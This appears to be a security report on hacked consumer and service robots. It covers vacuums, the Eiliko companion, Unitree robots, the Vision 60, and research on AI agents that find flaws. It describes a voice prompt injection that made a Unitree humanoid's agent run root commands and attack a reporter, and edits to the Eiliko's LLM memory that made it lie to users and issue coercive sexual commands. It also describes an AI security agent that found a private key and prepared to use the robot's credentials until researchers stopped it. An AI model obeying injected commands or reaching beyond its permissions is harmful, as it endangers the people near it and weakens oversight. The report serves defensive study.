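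No public evidence shows that criminals used the flaw, as Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) noted in December. This is only mildly reassuring, because an intruder with a genuine certificate would look like a vacuum to the server, and owners would have no way to notice. SharkNinja could best search its records for a certificate that had contacted thousands of devices, but its public statement doesn't mention such a search.

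### From report to repair

tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March. By his account, SharkNinja acknowledged the report on 12 March, told him on 27 April that it was reviewing the matter, and on 3 July promised to finish by 10 July. He also says that the company played down the severity and questioned whether the flaw deserved a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The July deadline passed without a fix. On 13 July he published his findings but withheld the code that would have made an attack easy to repeat.

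SharkNinja patched the flaw on 20 July, 141 days after the first report and seven days after publication. The next day Tom's Hardware added the company's reply that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability" and took privacy and data security "incredibly seriously".

The technical work probably did not cause the long delay. According to Tom's Hardware, an operator can correct such permissions by applying a narrower policy in its own AWS account, without new firmware. Changing the permissions of a large fleet carries some risk, because a rule that is too narrow could cut owners off from their vacuums. But SharkNinja made the change within a week of the flaw becoming public, which suggests that it could have acted much sooner.

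### Energize Lab and the edited memory

News broke in October 2026 that Azdoufal could access another fleet, the 68,000 Eiliko desktop robots made by Energize Lab. The Eiliko is a talking companion whose replies come from a large language model. The company's service held 13 million conversations, along with profiles of its users, more than 31,000 of whom were children. TechSpot reports that the service had inferred some of the profile information from the conversations. One profile described a 52-year-old woman as feeling isolated and having difficulty trusting her family.

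A reporter from The Verge bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. When the reporter asked whether the robot shared what it heard, it replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript of the conversation within minutes.

Azdoufal also changed the robot's behaviour by editing its stored memory and altering how its language model answered. Afterwards, according to TechSpot, it called the reporter Martha, said that a car crash had killed the reporter's parents, and maintained that the Earth is flat. Some of the model's safeguards still worked, such as its warning against getting into a stranger's car. In a later test, after the reporter reconnected the robot to the internet, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands. Azdoufal said that an attacker could make such changes to the whole fleet at once. Energize Lab did not answer questions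 about the findings.

Firmware signing would not have prevented this. Azdoufal changed the information and instructions that the language model received, so the robot could have passed every firmware check while telling a child that her parents were dead. To contain such a robot, its maker has to control who can edit its memory and instructions as carefully as who can replace its firmware.

Other AI toys have exposed conversations through even simpler failures. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) reports that anyone with a Gmail account could log in to a web console run by the toy maker Bondu and read about 50,000 chats. Miko, which makes a robot for children, apparently didn't even require a login to access the robot's audio replies. In a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office, two US senators told the company that their staff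 had found thousands of these replies open to the public.

### A boundary outside the home

The owner of a Romo or a Shark could not have fixed the flaw, because the faulty permissions were on the maker's side of the connection. Blocking incoming traffic at the router would not have helped either, because a stranger's commands would have arrived the same way as the owner's, over the connection the vacuum itself opens to the maker's server.

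Malwarebytes advised Shark owners to switch off remote control or disconnect the vacuum from Wi-Fi until the company acted. That works, but the owner loses the use of the app. Modern Robotics recommends putting smart devices on their own Wi-Fi network. An intruder who took over a vacuum there would have a harder time reaching the family's laptops, and the stolen Wi-Fi password would open only that network, but the intruder could still watch the living room through the vacuum's camera.

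A maker can easily repair a flaw on its server, because changing the permissions there protects every vacuum, including those whose owners never install updates. Flaws in the device itself take more work. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers seven models and product series from the Chinese maker Ecovacs that had a built-in cryptographic key and downloaded code without checking that it was intact. Fixing these flaws required five different firmware versions, and each one protects only the vacuums that have installed it.

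A repair on the server can also leave weaknesses on the device unfixed. Narrower permissions don't encrypt the Wi-Fi password stored on a Shark vacuum or remove the feature that runs system commands sent from the cloud. Unless SharkNinja has also changed the firmware, an intruder who took over the company's own cloud account might still be able to command the fleet.

The same permissions would matter if a model or program on the vacuum were the threat. tokay0 had to open a vacuum to get its certificate, but software with full control of the vacuum might already be able to use it. Before 20 July, such software could have sent commands to other homes without an outsider's help. It could also have switched off a firewall running on the vacuum. It could not have rewritten a correct permission list on Amazon's servers, so server-side authorisation is one of the more dependable limits on a misbehaving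 device, although it does not restrict what the device does in its own home or sends directly to other devices on the same Wi-Fi network.

Outsiders can't inspect the list. DJI announced its repair too early, and Azdoufal's working credential exposed the mistake when he tried it. Shuttleworth advises security professionals to verify that every device has a unique identity and that each identity can reach only its own resources. tokay0's experiment is a practical way to check the second point, since it needs only two vacuums that the tester owns. A maker or an independent laboratory could repeat it for every new model and after every change to the servers.

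## Unitree robots: data sent out and control taken nearby

DJI and SharkNinja could protect every vacuum at once by changing permissions on a server, because a stranger's commands had to pass through it. Unitree, the Chinese company that makes the G1 humanoid and several robot dogs, has also had flaws in its servers. But a stranger could also take over some of its robots from across a room by Bluetooth, which bypasses the owner's router. IEEE RAS reports that researchers have concentrated on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to buy.

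### A remote-access service in the Go1

The Go1, one of Unitree's older robot dogs, came with a remote-access service installed. The robot connected to an outside server, and other people could reach it through that connection. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reports that anyone who found the service's public web interface could see where Go1s were and, when a robot was online, watch its camera without logging in. An intruder could take full control of a dog if its owner had kept the default password.

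Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who have also exposed flaws in DJI drones, discovered the service while tinkering with their own Go1s. They confirmed the flaw by testing it on each other's robots. They also found that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point. It is unknown whether anyone spied through those robots.

Unitree said hackers had illegally obtained the management key for the service, which relied on another company's cloud, and used it to change data and programs on customers' robots. In a longer statement published by TechBullion, Unitree denied deliberately leaving backdoors and described the service as a way to demonstrate remote control to customers. The company also said the Go1 was completely offline by default. It changed the key on 24 March 2025 and shut the service down five days later.

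This explains how hackers might have got in, but not why the camera needed no login. Makris told Axios that he couldn't tell whether Unitree had meant to build a surveillance tool or whether this was "sloppy programming". Axios based its report of the shutdown on what Unitree said. The public record of the flaw also included advice to owners to disable the service on the robot itself, which would protect them if anyone reopened the server.

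### One key for every robot

In May 2025, Makris and Finisterre told Unitree about a second flaw, in how its robots join Wi-Fi. The owner's phone sends the network's name and password to the robot over Bluetooth. The robots encrypted this exchange, but every unit used the same key, so anyone who extracted it from one robot could send valid messages to any of them. The software also didn't check the text it received as the name and password, so an attacker could use that text to run programs with full privileges.

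IEEE RAS lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues add the R1 humanoid. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities, the dogs and humanoids had the same flaw because all Unitree models use firmware derived from one codebase, called MIT Cheetah.

The researchers said that Unitree stopped answering them in July, and they published their findings on 20 September. The magazine IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. The demonstration the researchers released only restarts a robot. Makris said that an intruder could also plant a program that sends out data and secretly stops the robot from installing new firmware, which Unitree needed for the repair. He was worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing.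 The researchers said that the force ignored their attempts to warn it.

On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon. There is little outside evidence of whether they worked. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reports that the video maker Benn Jordan could run commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password field. The robot may have had old firmware, so this doesn't prove that the update failed. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) recorded another critical flaw in the Go2 that let an attacker pass commands to the operating system. OffSeq knew of no attacks that used it.

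### What the G1 was sending

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes how the security company Alias Robotics examined what a G1 sends to its maker. The researchers dismantled the robot, copied its files, analysed its programs and watched its network traffic. On 9 September 2025, they recorded ten minutes of messages, capturing each one before the robot encrypted it so that they could read the contents. Alias sells security products for robots, and the report recommends AI security agents of the kind that Alias develops, so the report's measurements are worth considering separately from its conclusions.

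The G1 connected to two servers within five seconds of starting and sent them a status report of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds. The researchers found sound, video and maps circulating inside the robot but did not observe any of it leaving.

| Data | Where the researchers saw it | Shown to leave the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Battery state, joint positions and temperatures, tilt of the body | In the messages to the servers | Yes |
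| Programs running, processor and memory use | In the messages to the servers | Yes |
| Sound from the microphones | On the robot's internal network | No |
| Camera and depth images | On the internal network, with software for streaming to the cloud installed | No |
| Laser-scanned maps and satellite position | On the internal network | No |

In their shorter paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm from their limited inspection that the G1 was sending out sound, video or maps. The summary of the full report is less carefully worded and lists audio and visual data among what the G1 transmits. The security company Recorded Future (2026) later described the export of audio and video as something researchers had demonstrated.

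The amount of traffic also counts against the stronger claim. In ten minutes, the G1 sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, or about 2,500 bits a second. The report gives a rate roughly 400 times as high, 1.03 million bits a second, which may be the speed of short bursts rather than an average. Phone-quality speech at 12,000 bits a second would have required 900,000 bytes, and video far more. The main connection therefore can't have carried continuous video and probably didn't carry continuous sound. It could have carried a few photographs, because status reports account for at most 14,000 of the bytes. These figures exclude the robot's chat service, which had a separate connection.

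CIIRC CTU cautions that the public evidence on the G1 rests mainly on Alias's two papers and that nobody has replicated it at scale. Posch reports that Jordan saw "highly suspicious traffic" from his robot dog to Chinese servers, but doesn't say what the traffic contained. Even the confirmed data can be sensitive, because a long record of a robot's movements may reveal a building's layout and the routines of the people in it.

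Alias found no notice, no request for consent and no way to opt out. Six months earlier, in its statement about the Go1, Unitree had promised not to obtain user data without permission. Owners would find it hard to turn off the telemetry on the robot itself, because the G1 restarts the programs if someone stops them, and encryption keeps owners from editing the settings that name the servers. A firewall could block the known servers, but Mayoral-Vilches thinks only complete isolation is certain to keep the data from leaving.

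The same report nevertheless grades the G1's security B+ and calls it probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot. A table in the report lists the G1 as having no secrets built into its software, although the researchers had found an encryption key that was the same in every G1. heise online's *39C3* reports a harsher verdict from another security firm, DARKNAVY, which says mass manufacturers such as Unitree put their intellectual property ahead of their users' protection. The two judgements are more compatible than they seem, because encryption that hides a robot's settings from competitors is real security engineering but also hides them from the owner.

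### An AI agent on board

Alias also ran its own AI security agent on the G1 to test how far it could get into Unitree's systems. The agent listed the robot's connections and found a private key that any program on the robot could read. Unitree's message broker rejected a connection without credentials. The agent then prepared to connect with the robot's own credentials, but the researchers did not let it.

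The test did not establish the full report's claim that the G1 with this agent on board is "capable of compromising its own manufacturer's infrastructure". As with the Shark vacuums, the outcome of an attack would have depended on what the broker allowed the robot's credential to do. The agent itself may also have needed internet access. Its software ran on the robot, but agents of this kind often call a language model on a distant server. If this one did, blocking the internet would disable the agent as well.

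An intruder may be able to use the language-model agent already on a robot instead of bringing one. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at a German hacker congress in December 2025, Qu described how a DARKNAVY team took over a Unitree humanoid with one spoken or written sentence that caused its agent to run commands with full privileges. By combining this with a flaw in a cloud service, the team could control any Unitree robot connected to the internet, including its camera and speaker.

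Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, describes a demonstration that Qu gave to a reporter. After about a minute, the humanoid stopped responding to its controller. At Qu's command, it then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

Disconnecting the robot would block attacks through the cloud but not attacks through speech. Unitree could limit the damage by giving the agent fewer privileges, since a program that chats with visitors doesn't need to change the operating system.

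### A key that the cloud gave to anyone

By 2026, Unitree had a better design for Bluetooth setup, at least on the G1 EDU, a separate model of the humanoid. Each robot had its own key. A nearby device could request the key, but the robot sent it encrypted, and only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. In May 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme found that the cloud would do this for anyone with a free Unitree account without checking whether they owned the robot, much the same mistake SharkNinja had made.

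With the key, Laflamme could use the robot's Wi-Fi setup functions, where a memory-handling error let him run his own software with full privileges. He found a separate flaw in the robot's chat service, which accepted files uploaded from the local network without a login or proper checks. This flaw also allowed full control.

Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme on what an intruder could then do, including spying through the camera and microphones, replacing the image-recognition models, and disabling collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg). The last two matter for containment even without an outside attacker. If a program on the robot can switch off collision detection, it can't be relied on to limit that program.

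Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme's report. Of all the company's repairs, this one has the best outside confirmation, because Laflamme says it breaks his own attack. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), an attacker with an account linked to the target robot, or anyone who already had its key, could still use the route in late August.

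The faults in the robot itself took longer to fix. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists G1 EDU firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable to the Bluetooth attack. When Laflamme published on 27 August, The Hacker News could not identify any version that fixed either flaw. Modern Robotics reported in December that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that this version was said to block the attack, but Laflamme had not checked this.

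Even so, Unitree's conduct had improved. According to Qiao, the company set up a security department in the second half of 2025. A year after it stopped replying to Makris and Finisterre, it paid Laflamme a $5,000 bounty for the two flaws, and he called the collaboration close to ideal.

### From one robot to the next

Makris and Finisterre described the 2025 Bluetooth flaw as "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots within radio range and take them over without human help, and that each of those could then do the same. Laflamme made a similar claim about the flaw he found in 2026.

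Public tests have covered only the first step of a worm, in which one robot infects another. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that at GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai, a compromised robot infected another that was offline. Laflamme tried his attack on two G1s in one room, but his test did not extend to the second robot infecting a third, which a worm requires.

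GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), another catalogue entry for the 2025 flaw, marks it as not automatable, which seems to contradict the description "wormable". The label may only reflect that an attacker can't search the internet for robots with Bluetooth switched on. An infected robot can still find others within Bluetooth range.

Unitree could stop attacks from spreading more easily with the 2026 flaws than with those of 2025. In 2026, an attacker needed Unitree's cloud to open each new robot's key, so one change on the server broke the attack chain that Laflamme had demonstrated. The 2025 attack needed no server and used one key that worked on every robot, so Unitree could only repair that flaw robot by robot.

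How far a worm could spread depends on how densely robots are packed. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* puts the range of the 2025 attack at about 30 metres. A circle with that radius covers π × 30², or roughly 2,800 square metres. If robots stood still and were scattered at random across a city, percolation theory, the mathematics of how clusters join up, puts the threshold for citywide spread at an average of about 4.5 other robots within range of each one. That is around 1,600 robots per square kilometre, and walls would raise the number.

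Few if any neighbourhoods probably had that many Unitree robots in 2026. But in a laboratory with six G1s in one hall, every robot is in range of all the others. Humanoid Guide cites a report that universities, research institutes and independent developers bought 74% of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025, and universities and research institutes often keep several robots together. Robots also travel to trade fairs and demonstrations, and an infected one would carry the worm there.

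Switching off Bluetooth stops a stranger nearby from taking control this way. It protects much less against a program that already has full control of the robot, because the program may be able to switch the radio back on. A physical switch that cuts power to the radio would be more dependable.

### An American robot without a login

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) describes three flaws. In the most serious, the link between the robot and its control tablet had no encryption or authentication, so someone who recorded the tablet's traffic could imitate the tablet and take full control of the robot. The robot accepts such connections over mobile networks as well as Wi-Fi. The robot also let any device plugged into its ports join its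 internal network, and its app contained login credentials.

Nine months later, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) reported three more vulnerabilities. The robot's administration page had no login, so anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could watch the cameras, steer the robot and operate its emergency stop. A second flaw let someone with a modified app join a session unnoticed. A third let an attacker cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. It was caused by messages that lacked cryptographic protection, which closely resembles the worst problem of 2025.

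When INCIBE published, it had received no report of a fix for either set. Ghost Robotics may still have fixed something, but no one has publicly confirmed it, as Laflamme did when Unitree closed the gap in its cloud.

When the Go1 service came to light, John Moolenaar, the chair of a US congressional committee on China, called it "an intentional and dangerous breach of our national security". Makris and Finisterre, who had found it, could not say whether it was intentional. Intent is harder to infer from the flaw alone because the Vision 60, an American military robot, has a similar one. INCIBE classifies the Vision 60's open administration page and the G1 EDU's Bluetooth flaw as the same weakness, missing authentication for a critical function. The missing login on the American robot is presumably a mistake, and the same weakness on a Chinese robot may be one too.

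Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer whom Qiao interviewed, blames the industry's stage of development. Makers often ship robots with remote login and low-level control left open because researchers want them for debugging, whereas carmakers usually turn such functions off in mass-produced vehicles. This explanation fits Unitree, which sells mostly to researchers, teachers and consumers, but it is less convincing for the Vision 60, whose military buyers have good reason to demand a login.

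Security practices also vary within each country. DARKNAVY took control of a robot dog from Deep Robotics, another Chinese maker, in an hour. heise online reports that Boston Dynamics, an American competitor, has presented detailed security concepts for its robot dog Spot. A handful of companies is too small a sample to show which country builds safer robots, especially since researchers test cheap models the most.

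A robot's country of origin matters more for telemetry than for missing logins. Any intruder can exploit a missing login, whichever government they work for, but telemetry goes to the maker, and Mayoral-Vilches points out that Chinese law can require a company to give its data to the state. INCIBE's advisories on the Vision 60 cover who can control the robot, so they can't be used to compare its telemetry with Unitree's. The US communications regulator put Unitree on a national-security list in July 2026, but excluding Chinese robots would not fix missing logins on American ones.

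A new database suggests that the weaknesses extend well beyond these two makers. Modern Robotics reports that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, assessed 255 published flaws in robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of them (65.5%) over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% of the flaws it had collected in AI software.

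## Three consumer robots tested by an AI agent

Most of the people who found flaws in Unitree's robots and the Vision 60 were security specialists. In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argued in the study *Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era* that anyone with access to a top AI model can now find such flaws. They had used an AI agent to examine a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk, and a window-cleaning robot.

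The agent was CAI, developed by Alias Robotics, which had already tried it on the G1. CAI received each robot's product name but no manuals or earlier research. It looked for network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, built working attacks to confirm its findings. A human operator guided the tests and stepped in for safety when they reached the makers' cloud servers.

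The researchers list 38 flaws and rate 30 of them critical or high on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Most of the critical ones involve a missing login, a shared or exposed credential, or unsigned firmware.

| | Hookii Neomow lawnmower | Hypershell X exoskeleton | HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws listed | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| Critical or high | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Control without a login | Over the local network | Over Bluetooth | Over Bluetooth |
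| Shared or exposed credentials | One set for the whole fleet | The maker's email and database passwords | Cloud credentials in the phone app |
| Unsigned firmware | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

The exoskeleton checked new firmware only with a checksum, which catches accidental damage but which anyone can recalculate after changing the file.

IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes similar mistakes in robots tested in 2017. Its writer, who also co-authored the study, and a colleague tested more than a dozen robots and found nearly 50 flaws, including network services without a login, unencrypted traffic and unsigned updates.

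### A lawnmower with its own mobile connection

The Neomow had a debugging service that gave anyone on the same network full control without a login. It also stored its credentials for Hookii's message broker in readable form, and every Neomow had the same ones. The broker's administration page still had its default password. The researchers could see 267 connected robots through that page, and they confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. Giving each robot its own credentials would not have been enough to protect the fleet, because the broker's default password would still have worked.

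Someone else may already have been monitoring the broker. One outside client had stayed connected to it for 49 days and downloaded 725 MB, about 11 times as much as it sent. A lawnmower mostly sends data, so this client was probably not a lawnmower. It could have belonged to an intruder or to a business partner of Hookii's.

The mower sent its position every 30 seconds and other status data every five seconds, all unencrypted. In its list of flaws, the study also counts camera images and a 456 MB map of the property as part of this unencrypted stream. In the session the researchers recorded, however, the mower sent only 566,669 bytes, roughly a thousandth of the map's size. It tried more than 20 times to upload files over another connection, but the study doesn't identify their contents. As with the G1, there is stronger evidence for what the robot stores than for what it sends.

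The 4G modem may be the most important part for containment, because it bypasses the owner's router. The researchers found no documented way for an owner to turn it off. The study counts the modem itself as a high-severity flaw. That seems slightly harsh, since a machine working at the far end of a garden has good reason to use a mobile connection, but a switch to disable it would be a small addition.

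### Bluetooth without a login

The window cleaner has no internet connection of its own and reaches its maker's cloud service through the owner's phone. While the phone was away, a misbehaving program on the robot would be able to affect little beyond the room. But the robot accepted Bluetooth commands from anyone nearby, and the researchers confirmed 16 such commands, including movement, motor control and a factory reset. They warn that an intruder could switch off the suction while the robot is attached to a window.

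The study gives a range of up to about 70 metres, which comes from the radio module's data sheet, not a test. IOActive applies the same figure to the exoskeleton, although the study gives no range for it. The window cleaner also accepted unsigned firmware data. This showed that it did not check signatures, but the researchers sent only harmless test data and did not replace the robot's software.

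A Bluetooth connection to the exoskeleton gave access to 177 commands, including some that control the motors on the wearer's body. The researchers read the app's code and found a possible arithmetic error that might reverse a motor setting, but they have not demonstrated it. The exposed passwords gave access to a support mailbox with an estimated 3,300 emails, some containing recovery codes for PayPal and Shopify accounts.

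A firewall on the home router would not have contained any of these three robots. The lawnmower could bypass it through the mobile network, and the other two accepted commands from anyone close enough.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to contact all three makers. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". Neither the study nor IOActive's account the following month mentions a completed fix for any of the robots. The researchers chose not to request CVE numbers for the 38 flaws because they think the catalogue helps researchers build their reputations more than it helps get flaws fixed.

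### Has AI removed the need for expertise?

The study's summary states that CAI discovered the 38 flaws "in an automated manner" and that finding them would previously have taken months of specialised research. The body of the paper makes weaker claims. It states that CAI "helped identify" the flaws and took roughly seven hours, compared with an estimated 33 hours of expert work (about one working week), which makes CAI nearly five times as fast. According to the paper, these times are approximate, cover only active analysis and were not measured under controlled conditions.

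An outside team also examined the exoskeleton in a human-led exercise, which took about five hours and produced similar results. This is the study's best comparison with human work, and it suggests that the exoskeleton's flaws were never hard for a specialist to find. IOActive similarly concedes that the barrier of expertise was "thin" in 2017.

The study did not properly test the claim, because it did not give the agent to anyone who had never examined a robot. The people who ran it work in robot security, and one of them, Olivier Laflamme, later published the flaws in the G1 EDU. Experienced operators know which results to examine further and when to stop, and the study cannot separate that contribution from the agent's. The Romo owner who used an AI assistant to build a remote control is arguably better evidence that the work has become more accessible, though he is only one person.

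Some of the 38 findings have weaker evidence than others. Two come only from reading code, a third is inferred from a chip's default settings, and the researchers saw a fourth once but couldn't reproduce it. Two more concern privacy rather than software flaws. For one of these, CAI tried 18 web addresses where the window cleaner's cloud service might have handled requests for personal data and found nothing at any of them, but the company might still answer such requests by email.

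As with Alias's report on the G1, the authors have something to sell, and so does IOActive, which offers security assessments. There is still little reason to doubt the missing logins, which are easy to check and which other researchers keep finding in other robots. The claim about expertise calls for more caution because it rests on the authors' own estimates. The study does support the claim that a skilled person with an AI agent can find basic flaws in an unfamiliar robot within hours.

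### Flaws that are harder to find

Research from later in 2026 is stronger evidence of AI's ability, because the targets were much better defended. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose models to look for flaws in operating systems, drivers, web applications and device firmware. They found about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system many robots run on, and more than 20 of the bugs have received CVE numbers. One bug had remained in the kernel for over four years despite constant automated testing and several rounds of human review. After a testing tool triggered the crash, an agent worked out its cause in several hours without help.

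The agent struggled to turn that flaw into a working attack. It failed at one step for two days, until a human expert solved it by using an unrelated part of the kernel. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that complex flaws in a hardened system still need human expertise at critical points. This limit may not last long, because their agents ran on models from the first half of 2026, and they note that models with more security training already existed.

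In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in the firmware and hardware designs of security chips, which check a device's other software when it starts. Project maintainers have confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown flaws. In one set of firmware, all 24 findings from the system using Gemini 3.8 Flash were correct, compared with 67% to 79% of findings from simpler setups using the same model.

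The system also missed many flaws. MacDonald and colleagues tested it on 34 known flaws that developers had fixed after the models' training ended. It found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. With Flash, the agents had noticed 18, but the system's review stages dismissed eight of them as false alarms or harmless. Repeated scans also gave different results. Of the 25 issues found across five scans, 16 appeared in only one. A single clean scan therefore doesn't prove that a maker's firmware is safe, and an attacker may need only one of the flaws it missed.

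This work also still requires expertise. Before the agents begin each project, someone has to know what an attacker can control and what the chip must protect, and describe both in a document of up to 90 lines.

Many of the flaws in these chips are logic errors, in which the software does the wrong thing without crashing. The missing ownership check in Unitree's cloud was one. Modern Robotics reports that in results Anthropic presented on 2 December 2026, its Claude models found 11 of 21 known logic errors when researchers simply gave them the code. None of these tests involved a household robot. *VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest. It used one agent to detect flaws in connected devices and another to exploit them in ten scenarios, but the targets were practice systems made vulnerable on purpose.

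A list of the machines a program is allowed to command can understate its reach, because a program that can find a neighbouring machine with no login can command that machine too. The models in these tests were probably far more capable than anything that fits on a G1, but an open debugging service like the lawnmower's takes much less skill to find than a bug in the Linux kernel. Makers can use the same ability to find flaws before a product goes on sale. MacDonald and colleagues' system already checks proposed code changes for three security-chip projects and scanned more than 800 in four months.

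### What a count of flaws leaves out

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call their three robots representative but acknowledge that three products can't represent the whole market. The database that the Robotic Hacking Community launched on 2 December 2026 offers a wider view. Of the 1,134 recorded flaws the group assessed, an attacker could exploit 897 (79.1%) over a network or from nearby. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware. The other 229 presumably required access to software on the machine.

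Only 255 of these records (22%) are specific to robots, since the database also covers drones and AI software. Only about half of the 255 have confirmed fixes. The group judged that 81 of the 255 could have serious effects on physical safety, but it stresses that this is its own analysis and that nobody has demonstrated attacks with those effects.

The group may not be fully independent. Researchers from VicOne, a security company that also helped build the database, are credited with organising the group's public event, the Robotic Hacking Village. VicOne describes the community as vendor-neutral in *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions*, but the company sells robot security and so benefits from alarming totals. A larger problem is that it is unclear what such totals measure.

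The three robots' flaws closely resemble the published ones, with weak points in radios and cloud accounts rather than in hardware. It is harder to determine whether the three resemble the robots that people own, because each record describes a flaw rather than a device. The lawnmower had nine listed flaws, and 267 robots were connected to its broker. SharkNinja's single permissions mistake may have exposed as many as 674,000 devices in one region, yet a count of flaws would make the lawnmower look nine times as bad.

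Researchers also differ in how they divide flaws into entries. The lawnmower's nine, for example, include two about its unencrypted traffic. A single INCIBE notice in July 2026 added three records for one model, Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, and that number doesn't depend on how many units were sold.

Vulnerability counts miss many flaws. A database that relied on CVE numbers, for example, would contain none of the 38 from the March study. In an older forum discussion, *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, one contributor argued that the official US catalogue held few robot flaws because people had not submitted them. By that reasoning, a robot with no recorded flaws may be well built, or nobody may have checked it.

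The figure for fixes has similar gaps. A maker may repair a flaw on its server without telling anyone, so the database would have no confirmed fix to record. A maker may also release new firmware that half its customers never install. To estimate how many devices are unsafe, a researcher would need to know how many of each model are in use and how many of those still have at least one serious flaw. Makers are best placed to know most of that.

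### Scores for three humanoids

Rating whole robots avoids some of these problems. In their 2025 review, Surve and colleagues scored three humanoid robots on how well their defences cover 39 known types of attack. Digit, a warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, scored 79.5%. Unitree's G1 EDU scored 48.9%, and SoftBank's Pepper, which greets and talks to people, scored 39.9%.

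The method drops attacks that don't apply to the robot and weights each of the rest by its estimated likelihood times its impact. It then multiplies each defence's effectiveness by how fully the robot implements it. A defence that is 75% effective but half implemented counts as 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5%. Two such defences against the same attack count together as 1 − (0.625 × 0.625), or about 61%. The robot's score is the weighted average of these combined defence values across the remaining attacks.

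Surve and colleagues relied on data sheets and official documents and did not test the robots, so they could easily have missed an undocumented service with no login. They varied their estimates at random by up to 25% in 1,000 simulations, which gave margins of about three to four percentage points. Random errors partly cancel out across so many attacks and defences, but a data sheet that overstates a robot's security would push the score in one direction, and the simulations would not reveal it.

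The researchers also warn against treating the scores as a ranking. A simpler robot can score higher because it lacks components attackers would target, so Digit's 79.5% and Pepper's 39.9% don't mean that Digit is twice as safe.

Another weakness of the formula for assessing containment is that it treats defences as independent, so adding one never lowers the score. But a program with full control of a robot may be able to switch off several defences at once, including collision detection on the G1 EDU.

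## Botnets of household devices

Criminals have built botnets from hijacked cameras, routers and television boxes for at least ten years, which has left a record of what happens when unwanted software gets onto millions of household devices. None of the botnet software described below was an AI model, so it is limited evidence about how to contain one.

### Mirai and the factory password

The Mirai malware appeared in 2016 and at its peak ran on about 600,000 devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and home routers. It could log in to them because makers had shipped whole product lines with the same few passwords, which owners rarely changed. Criminals used the devices for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic from many machines until it fails. In October 2016, one of these attacks hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites,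 and made Twitter, Netflix and other services unreachable for hours in parts of the United States and Europe.

Restarting a device removed Mirai, because the program lived only in working memory, but Mirai could reinfect the device within minutes if its password was unchanged. Xiongmai, a Chinese maker of camera parts, recalled some webcams. Three young Americans pleaded guilty in December 2017 to creating the botnet, but one of them had published its code more than a year earlier, and criminals still use it. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes a botnet built on Mirai's framework that turns edge devices into lasting relays for other people's traffic.

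### BadBox 2.0 and devices infected before sale

HUMAN Security, an American company that fights advertising fraud, described the BadBox 2.0 botnet in March 2025 and counted about a million infected devices. Google put the number above 10 million in July, when it sued 25 unnamed people over the botnet. Most of the devices were cheap television boxes, tablets, projectors and car entertainment screens running Android without Google's certification. According to the FBI, some already carried the malicious software when people bought them, and others got it from apps that buyers had to download during setup. The operators earned money from fake clicks on advertisements and from renting out the homes' internet connections.

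No setting on the device could make up for these owners' lack of a trustworthy supplier. Firmware signing would have done little to protect them, because someone who can install malicious software at the factory may also be able to get it signed. Blocking incoming connections would not have helped either, for the same reason as with the robot vacuums.

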